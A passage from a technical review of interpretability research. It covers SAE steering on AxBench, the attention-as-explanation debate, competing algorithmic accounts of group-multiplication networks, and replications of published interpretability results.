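To match features with tags, they treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. They scored every pair of feature and tag by F1, adjusted as if each tag applied to one post in a thousand, which heavily penalises false positives. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They steered with each feature and had a language model rate the responses, as in AxBench.

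Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE steering matched the LoRA score published in AxBench, around 0.6, on several of the sites, but prompting still did better. They tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the sites and held out layer 17 and the other four sites, so the result doesn't depend on settings fitted to the same data. However, their steering did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

Two of their examples show how AxBench's score works. With a feature matched to the tag "alcohol", the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives an overall score of 1.5. With a feature matched to "China", the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The concept rating was again 2, but the overall score was 0 because the response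 ignored the question.

They also found errors in the judge's scores. When steered with a feature matched to "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave it a 0 for the concept. When steered with a feature matched to "ornithology", the model turned Walt Disney's biography into the life of a bird, and the judge again gave it a 0. Errors like these probably hurt SAEs more than prompting, because a prompted model is given the concept's name and is likely to use it. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some questions, but the results showed no clear bias between methods.

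Two controls help explain the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old Neuronpedia labels, the features still outscored randomly chosen ones, so the procedure finds features that steer better as well as labels that fit better. Removing the output score made only a modest difference. This is surprising given the first reply, because the rest of the procedure uses only information about which posts activate a feature. It may be because the procedure requires a close match with a broad topic over whole posts, whereas many of the features that Arad and colleagues rejected were active on particular words.

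The other control concerns sparsity. Jørgensen and Hansen had noted that AxBench used fairly dense SAEs and, citing Wang and colleagues, suggested that this might help explain its low scores. But in their own tests, denser SAEs steered about as well as very sparse ones with 10 or 11 active features per token. They present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better predictor of steering performance among sparse SAEs, not that sparse SAEs steer better. Both findings can be right, particularly because Jørgensen and Hansen chose well-matched features at every level of sparsity. Their result is still evidence against density as the explanation for AxBench's low scores.

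### The protocols side by side

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per layer, fixed in advance | the same, minus those the filter drops | the 50 best pairs of feature and tag |
| Labels | descriptions by language models | the same | one- or two-word user tags |
| Instructions per concept | 10, from AlpacaEval | 10, matched to the type of concept | 20, from AlpacaEval |
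| Choice of strength | per concept, on 5 responses | per concept, on 5 responses | per pair, on 15 responses at a time |
| Intervention | add the feature's direction | raise the feature's value | fix the feature's value |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini (the paper names both) |
| Harmonic mean | per response | per concept, after averaging | per response |
| Rival methods rerun | all | none | prompting |

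The choice of concepts matters most. In AxBench, the experimenter names a concept and the method has to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead search thousands of features and many tags for matching pairs, then test those pairs. They don't choose the pairs by steering score, so the selection is fair, but it answers a different question. High scores show that an SAE contains features that steer reliably towards some topics and that a researcher can find them, but not that it has a usable feature for a topic someone else has chosen.

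The Stack Exchange tags are also easier labels than AxBench's concepts. "Baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Prompting also did better with the tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simpler labels better. They didn't retrain LoRA on the tags, so when SAEs matched LoRA, the SAEs had easy labels and LoRA had hard ones. With the tags, LoRA might well have improved as much as prompting did.

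Jørgensen and Hansen have a partial answer. Both methods had the same tags and the same judge, so if easier labels were the whole explanation, SAE steering should have stayed as far behind prompting as before. Instead, most of that gap closed on the concept rating alone. This is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do, but it is less useful for the comparison with LoRA, which depends on the overall score.

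AxBench and the reply differ less in how they chose the steering strength than the reply suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and that they improved on this by tuning each pair separately. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength "independently for every concept", and each concept has its own feature. The reply did use more evidence for its choices. AxBench chose among 14 strengths using five responses, most of which would have scored zero for an SAE, while the reply chose among 20 strengths using 15 responses at a time. The better tuning doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got results they describe as largely consistent with the published ones.

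The type of intervention does not seem responsible either. Wu and colleagues also tried fixing a feature at a set value, and on the 9B model this scored lower at both layers than adding the feature's direction.

### Which claims the replies reach

AxBench's central claim is that prompting steers better than any of the representation-based methods, and neither reply disputes it. The best SAE score that Arad and colleagues report is about half of prompting's, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that their method is not fully competitive with prompting. They argue that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. This training explains why prompting works better, but it is not a reason to use an SAE to control a model.

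Both replies successfully challenge the claim that SAEs are inherently bad at steering. The published score of 0.165 is for SAE features taken at random with automatic labels, and selecting or relabelling the features improves it considerably. Wu and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they attributed part of the result to the labels.

The comparison between SAEs and difference-in-means is the most likely to change. Difference-in-means had a small published lead (0.239 to 0.165), and selecting features improves SAE scores by more than that. But neither reply tested difference-in-means under its own protocol, so nobody has shown that selected SAE features beat it on the same concepts with the same judge. The replies also don't address AxBench's results on detecting concepts.

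The full title of the 2026 paper is *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Its abstract is more restrained, calling the work a "partial rebuttal" and the performance "close to on par" with LoRA. The title is defensible only if "simple baselines" means weak ones such as difference-in-means, using their published scores. SAEs already outperformed some simple methods in AxBench, and prompting, the simplest baseline, still outperforms SAEs in both papers.

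Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAE steering as a way to check whether a feature's label is right. They call it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product, but they think it can help researchers test labels. AxBench's overall score is a poor measure of how well steering does this. The answer about Beijing scored 0 because it was useless to the person asking about Alabama, yet it is good evidence that the feature has something to do with China.

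## Rival explanations of the same model

Some critics show that a test is too weak and also offer a rival explanation of the same network. They have given different accounts of which words mattered to text classifiers and of which algorithm small networks use to multiply permutations.

### Attention weights in text classifiers

Many text classifiers of the 2010s used an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and computes a vector $h_t$ for each word $t$. An attention module then gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted average:

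$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and treated the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading. The formula itself shows that the model uses the weights. What they doubted was that a large weight on a word means the word was responsible for the output. They ran three tests on models trained for classification, question answering and inference between sentences:

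- **Agreement with other measures.** They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient (how much the output responds to a small change in the word), and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. On IMDb film reviews $\tau$ averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on just over two thirds of word pairs. On a set of newsgroup posts it was close to 0.1.
- **Shuffling.** They randomly reassigned a text's weights to its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny.
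- **Adversarial search.** For each text, they looked for the weights that differed most from the original ones while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They often came close to the largest difference possible.

In one negative film review, the model's original attention weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the adversarial weights highlighted "was". With either set of weights, the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for that prediction.

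Rewriting the score as $\sum_t \alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$ shows why such weights are easy to find. An LSTM's vector for one word also carries information from the words around it, so the values of $\theta\cdot h_t$ can become similar across a review. If they are all about −4.6, the prediction is 0.01 regardless of how the weights are distributed. This also fits Jain and Wallace's finding that $\tau$ on IMDb rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

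Changing the attention weights did change the prediction when a few words were enough to indicate the answer, as in hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes.

### The reply's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on agreement convincing but disputed the adversarial search. The search had detached the attention weights from the module that computes them and found new weights for each text separately. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output. Nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four tests, using LSTMs on the two-class datasets.

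Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test sets all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Another test retrains the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It hardly varied on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied a lot on patients without diabetes. This makes the adversarial results for those patients less surprising. It also weakens the case for using attention as an explanation there, since a heat map that changes with the random seed is a poor guide to what the task requires.

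In the third test, attention weights from an LSTM guide a small MLP that sees each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, the MLP should do better with them. The last test trains an adversary properly. A second model $a$ learns to match the predictions of the base model $b$ while moving its attention away, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b).$$

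The first term measures the difference between the predictions, the second measures the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row has the scores for the adversary's weights.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
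| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, the adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights were a better guide for the MLP than the weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets they were a much better guide than the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures real information about which words matter.

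That is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they explain the LSTM. Suppose the LSTM's vector for "was" includes information from "waste". Attention to "was" would then correctly identify the vector that the LSTM's prediction depends on, but it wouldn't help an MLP that receives only the word "was". The test therefore measures whether attention points to words that are informative by themselves.

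The results from the trained adversary support Jain and Wallace more than the title of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply suggests. On IMDb, an adversary whose attention weights were an average distance of 0.615 from the base model's, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the base model. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversarial attention exists for LSTMs on some tasks, and say that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they maintain that the original search greatly exaggerated the effect, because it could move the weights much further than the trained adversary could for the same change in prediction.

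Neither adversary is quite a rival explanation of the original model. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed, so their result is about that network, but with attention weights its attention module might never produce. They acknowledge that such weights may be unlikely under the module. Wiegreffe and Pinter made sure that a trained module produces the weights, but they had to train another network to do it. The second network's heat map could describe that network faithfully without being evidence against the first network's heat map. The trained adversary does show that good performance on the task doesn't require a model to attend to particular words.

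### Two meanings of "explanation"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". A *faithful* explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, while a *plausible* one gives a person a reasonable justification, whether or not the model worked that way. Jain and Wallace were asking for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that papers offering plausible rationales never needed attention to be unique, and that testing plausibility requires human judges, which neither they nor Jain and Wallace used. They hold that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, but accept that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement for someone who wants to know what led the model to its prediction.

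Jain and Wallace acknowledge in the original paper that their search may be turning up other plausible explanations, and that attention might give sufficient reasons without giving all of them. They would still want a model to highlight every plausible explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and measured the effect. Larger weights tended to matter more, but a ranking based on gradients often predicted the effects better. They call attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This is about the strongest conclusion that the evidence on either side supports.

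Both papers in this exchange passed peer review in the same year, at NAACL and EMNLP, two of the main conferences on language processing. The reply began as a blog post. After an online discussion, Jain and Wallace revised their preprint to address some of the points raised, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's peer-reviewed reply responds to the revision. Jain and Wallace had also released their code, which Wiegreffe and Pinter used and thanked them for.

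Later papers drew different lessons from the dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits the critique with inspiring new forms of attention meant to be more faithful, and cites a paper questioning the need to use attention to explain models when saliency methods exist. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) presents the reply's position as a caution against taking the same stance in every case, and encourages researchers to test each model and task. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with the reply and runs a similar test, deleting the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

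### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

A heat map is a vague explanation, whereas the rival explanations in the other exchange are complete algorithms. The networks they describe are small enough to test on every input.

A permutation rearranges a fixed list of items. The product $xy$ of two permutations is the result of doing $y$ and then $x$. All the permutations of $n$ items form a group called $S_n$, which has 6 members for $n=3$ and 120 for $n=5$. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take $x$ and $y$ and pick out $xy$. The network scores each candidate answer $z$ by

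$$f(z\mid x,y)=c(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\bigr].$$

Neuron $i$ adds a number for $x$ to a number for $y$. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero, and the output weight $u_i(z)$ determines how much the result raises or lowers the score of each candidate $z$. Training sets all these numbers, including the constant $c(z)$.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks compose permutations by multiplying matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. For example, $S_3$ has a representation made of 2×2 matrices that rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle, moving its corners as the permutation moves the items. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each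 $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $z=xy$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and proposed that it checks many simple conditions, such as whether $xy$ sends item 1 to place 3. This condition holds exactly when $y$ sends 1 to the place that $x$ sends to 3. The permutations that send 1 to 3 form a coset, which is the set produced by multiplying every member of a subgroup (here, the permutations that leave 1 in place) by one fixed permutation.

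A neuron can check this by assigning the values 2, 0 and −2 to the places 1, 2 and 3. Let $l(x)$ be the value of the place that $x$ sends to 3, and let $r(y)$ be minus the value of the place to which $y$ sends 1. If the places match, the two numbers sum to zero. If they don't, the sum is nonzero, and when it is positive the neuron lowers the logit of every candidate that sends 1 to 3. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases. Nine such neurons, one for each pair of an item and a place, are enough for $S_3$.

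Let $x$ swap 1 and 2, and let $y$ swap 2 and 3. Their product sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The two algorithms score the six candidates as follows:

| Candidate $z$ | Matrix algorithm | Coset algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3→1 (correct) | 2 | 0 |
| swap 2 and 3 | 0 | −2 |
| swap 1 and 2 | 0 | −2 |
| swap 1 and 3 | 0 | −4 |
| leave everything in place | −1 | −4 |
| 1→3→2→1 | −1 | −4 |

Both choose the right answer, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.89.

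### Evidence that fits both

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on $S_5$ and found that its output scores were close to a sum of traces from just two representations. These traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the real scores with them cut the test loss by 70%. The input weight matrices had a rank of 17, the number the two representations require, out of a possible 120.

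The match with traces doesn't prove that the network multiplies matrices. In $S_3$, the trace is the number of items that $z$ and $xy$ send to the same place, minus one, so a network that only counts shared cosets will also produce scores that correlate with traces. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version. They also looked for the matrix products in the hidden layer and found them only for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd.

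Their own evidence came from 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. Most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup, a pattern the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. Removing the neurons that failed a loose test for this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks on $S_5$. Reversing the sign of $l$ alone destroyed performance, but reversing $l$ and $r$ together did no harm. Replacing ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, with the absolute value lowered the loss.

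They thank Bilal Chughtai for discussions and Neel Nanda for telling them not to "hold back for fear of offending" him. They concede that the concentration on a few representations is striking and that the matrix algorithm could solve the task.

The interventions turned out to be weaker evidence than they looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Zhengxuan Wu of the DAS and AxBench papers.) Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so a network can't solve the task with the coset algorithm. Yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction:

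| Intervention | Adding modulo 53 | $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| exchange the weights for $x$ and $y$ | 3.85% | 1% |
| reverse the sign of $l$ | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 99.69% | 100% |
| replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| add noise with a positive mean | 49.80% | 88% |
| add noise with a negative mean | 83.17% | 98% |

This is a good control because it applies the critic's test to a case where the explanation is known to be false. It does not challenge the coset pattern in the neurons, but the interventions are no longer evidence for the coset algorithm over others.

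### One structure behind both accounts

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how the ReLU step works. In the coset account, $l$ and $r$ cancel in the right cases, but many choices of numbers would do that, and some of them would also nearly cancel in the wrong cases, making the network fail. The account also omits the constant $c(z)$, which was large in practice.

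Their own account is based on what they call a $\rho$-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of $\rho$ permute. For $S_3$, the vectors can be the corners of the triangle. The values 2, 0 and −2 in the example are then the corners' positions along one fixed direction in the plane. A neuron compares the position of one corner after $x$ acts with the position of another after $y$ acts. Each pair of corners has a neuron, and all the neurons use the same direction.

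The coset pattern follows because two permutations that move a corner to the same place give the neuron the same number. The link with representations also follows, because each of these numbers is a weighted sum of matrix entries. Wu and colleagues prove the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form. Rearranging their formula shows that, instead of the matrix algorithm's plain product $\rho(x)\rho(y)$, the output layer in effect reads $\rho(x)\,Z\,\rho(y)$, where $Z$ is a fixed matrix.

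The new account explains why networks learn one of $S_5$'s two closely related four-dimensional representations far more often than the other, which the matrix account had left open. The smallest $\rho$-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

It also corrects Stander and colleagues, who attributed the concentration on single representations to the cosets. A function that is constant on cosets generally mixes several representations, so the coset pattern can't fully explain the concentration.

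### Scoring explanations by the accuracy they prove

Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. They turn an explanation into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights are exactly what the explanation says they should be.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other candidate in the idealised network.
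3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of them right.

The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A false explanation can't inflate it, because an idealised network that is unlike the real one makes the limit in step 3 large. Trying every input always gives the exact accuracy, so a proof counts in an explanation's favour only if it is also faster than that. For a group with $|G|$ members and a network with $m$ neurons, trying every input takes time proportional to $m|G|^3$, while the explanation-based proofs take time proportional to $m|G|^2$. The $\rho$-set account saves time in step 2 because the margin is the same for every input and can be found from just one.

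They trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and obtained these averages:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| cosets | 0% | not given |
| $\rho$-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| $\rho$-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not given |

The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others, so the 50.4% doesn't mean that the account half explains each network. In many of the failures, the neurons didn't all use the same direction or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues found these departures by investigating networks with poor bounds. The 91.7% therefore describes only the networks that remain once the known exceptions are excluded, and 50.4% is the fairer figure for the account as a whole. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.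 The score revealed that gap, which the earlier checks had missed, since all the networks Wu and colleagues examined had both the coset pattern and the concentration on representations.

The 0% for cosets is harder to interpret. The coset account doesn't fix all the weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about the rest. They admit that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and they say a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation. They also wrote the proof for the account they were criticising, and a defender could answer by publishing a better one. The comparison has no separate entry for the matrix algorithm, although the abstract says that neither earlier explanation gave a useful bound alone.

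A proof-based score can settle some disputes between explanations. If an explanation gives a tight bound quickly, its idealised network must be close to the real one, and a rival that describes quite different weights is wrong about that network. A bound of zero does not settle the dispute, because the explanation may be false, incomplete or badly translated into a proof. The score also cannot choose between two descriptions of the same weights, as the general results on non-uniqueness would suggest.

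One explanation refutes another when the two make incompatible claims about a network and only one matches the network. This test counts against two earlier claims, that the hidden layer carries out an ordinary matrix product and that cosets alone account for the pattern in the weights. But the observations behind both claims follow from the newer $\rho$-set account, so it mostly refines its predecessors.

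Modular addition has a similar history. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks add numbers by treating them as angles and using trigonometric identities, and Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is their matrix algorithm applied to rotations. How the ReLU neurons multiply the sines and cosines remained unclear. In 2024 Yip and colleagues proposed that the neurons together approximate an integral. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ written as angles,

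$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\cos(z+2\phi)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[\cos(x+\phi)+\cos(y+\phi)\bigr]\,d\phi\;\propto\;\Bigl|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\Bigr|\cos(x+y-z).$$

The last factor is largest when $z=x+y$, as the earlier account requires. The factor before it, which was not part of that account, shrinks to zero when $x$ and $y$ are half a turn apart. This explains why a network needs several frequencies even though one would be enough to identify every number.

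These proofs are possible because the networks are tiny. Brute force on $S_5$ covers 14,400 input pairs and takes about two seconds, so researchers can check every guarantee against the true accuracy. They can't do this for a language model because it has too many possible inputs to list. The method also needs an explanation precise enough to specify weights. The attention exchange never had one, since a heat map marks certain words as important but doesn't show what the network computes from them.

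## Replications: rerunning published interpretability results

Unlike proofs about tiny networks, results on language models depend on a sample of prompts, a particular training run and a good deal of code, and any of these can contain a mistake or a lucky accident. To find out, someone has to do the work again, which can mean three different things:

- **Rerunning the code** on the original data and model shows whether the published numbers follow from the released files. It can expose bugs and missing steps, but anyone who reuses flawed data without checking it will get the same flawed result.
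- **Rebuilding the result** from the paper's description shows whether it depends on details the paper left out. If the rebuilt version disagrees with the original, either of them may contain the error.
- **Extending the result** to other models, prompts or datasets shows how widely it holds. A failure here limits the claim without showing that the original experiment was wrong.

Replicating a result does not settle what it means. The developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) retrained it on GPT-2 small and got nearly the same accuracies as Makelov and colleagues, but the two groups still disagreed about whether the result was an illusion.

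### Facts against context in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

In 2024 Ortu and colleagues studied what a language model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy the prompt and answer "Google". Ortu and colleagues described these as two competing mechanisms. They reported that information about the fact appears at the subject ("iPhone") and information about the false alternative at the word "Google". They also reported that attention affects the outcome more than the MLPs do, and that a few attention heads largely determine it. They found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

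Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reran the main experiments of the "Competition of Mechanisms" study with a version of the original code, then extended them, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). The original code was scattered over several branches of a repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they worked. Some contained errors that made the results differ from the published ones.

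A larger problem was that many prompts didn't meet the stated selection criterion. Ortu and colleagues said they kept only prompts that the model completes with the correct fact when nothing contradicts it. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. So in nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, the false statement contradicted a fact that wasn't the model's top prediction to begin with. Dotsinski and colleagues merged the two sets and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

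Dotsinski and colleagues report reproducing the main findings in both models on the corrected data, so the faulty filter doesn't seem to have produced them. The one exception, which the abstract doesn't mention, is that in Pythia the subject position had little influence on the factual answer at any layer. The words expressing the relation ("was developed by") mattered more. They add that the original paper's own results, which the replication matched, don't support its claim about the subject in Pythia either.

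The extensions narrowed the claims further:

- **A newer model.** In Llama 3.1 8B, a single head contributed heavily to the copied answer, but the contribution to the factual answer was spread over many heads. The heads were much less specialised than in the older models.
- **Different wording.** Some prompts ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") instead of repeating the false sentence, and others replaced "Redefine" with a word such as "Verify". These changes markedly lowered the score of the false answer. That suggests the copying mechanism may partly be a habit of finishing a repeated sentence.
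- **Different topics.** More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers. In some categories the subject already contained the right answer, as "Toyota Corolla" would in a question about its maker.

An intervention in the original paper multiplies the attention from two GPT-2 heads to the false word by five. Dotsinski and colleagues found it ineffective on topics that were rare in the original data. They tried a second dataset with a different mix of topics, but only 228 of its 8,346 prompts passed the filters, and they call those results tentative.

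The Llama result counts against the suggestion that the pattern persists as models get larger. But Llama also differs from GPT-2 and Pythia in design and training, so its different result may not be due to size. The Llama result doesn't refute the account of GPT-2 and Pythia.

All of this took 57 hours of computing for the final results and another 40.5 for tests and failed runs, on a machine with one high-end GPU. The researchers' time presumably cost more than the computing. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) offers an open-source framework that might save some of that time by combining recording, intervention and evaluation, which existing libraries tend to handle separately. The paper demonstrates the framework by reproducing two established interpretability studies.

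### The same autoencoder, trained twice

Anyone who trains an SAE can try to replicate their own result by changing the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. If SAEs find the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested two seeds and reported in an appendix that its training runs were robust to the seed.

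Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a preprint that later appeared at ICLR 2026. SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 6,000 in another. To match them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

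They first trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share was essentially the same when each feature was matched to its nearest neighbour, so strict one-to-one pairing doesn't explain the low overlap.

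The share of features unique to one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend significantly better than one that falls to zero, though nine seeds provide little data for predicting where the trend ends.

Features that recurred across more seeds had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features were also interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. That feature's closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. A researcher who trains one SAE and reads its features will therefore miss others that are just as easy to interpret. This matters for Peng and colleagues'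 defence of SAEs as tools for discovery, because another seed might have suggested different hypotheses.

The earlier reports of stability may also be right. Paulo and Belrose note that previous work found over 90% of features shared between seeds on GPT-2, using smaller, standard ReLU SAEs. They also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with TopK SAEs. Overlap decreased with SAE size and increased with longer training.

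Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma collection started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers using that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped. Many of the studies of probing and steering also relied on the collection, but because of the shared seed, nobody can measure seed stability by comparing the SAEs within it.

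They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, and that one shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than saying that SAE features are arbitrary.

### Features that don't come back

A feature may be missing from a second SAE because that SAE found nothing there, or because it divided up the same part of the activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these apart by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changing only the starting weights. For a feature with decoder direction $e_i$ in one SAE, they measured how often it reappeared in the other 95:

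$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_j \cos\bigl(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr].$$

The bracket is 1 if any feature in SAE $k$ has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with $e_i$, and 0 otherwise. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time, and unstable if at most 5%.

The average was about 0.75, which means that a typical pair of these SAEs shared three quarters of their features. That looks much better than 42%, but the experiments differ in the model, the part of the model and the number of features. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, an easier test than requiring the encoder to match as well. Where the two papers examined the same question, they agree that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones:

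| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the more stable designs reconstruct the activations less well, so a researcher can't pick a design on stability alone. Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8% of the features in the main TopK setup were still unstable.

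The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, but deleting the stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

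Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different choices of axes within the same space. Suppose one SAE uses the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no features count as shared under the 0.7 rule.

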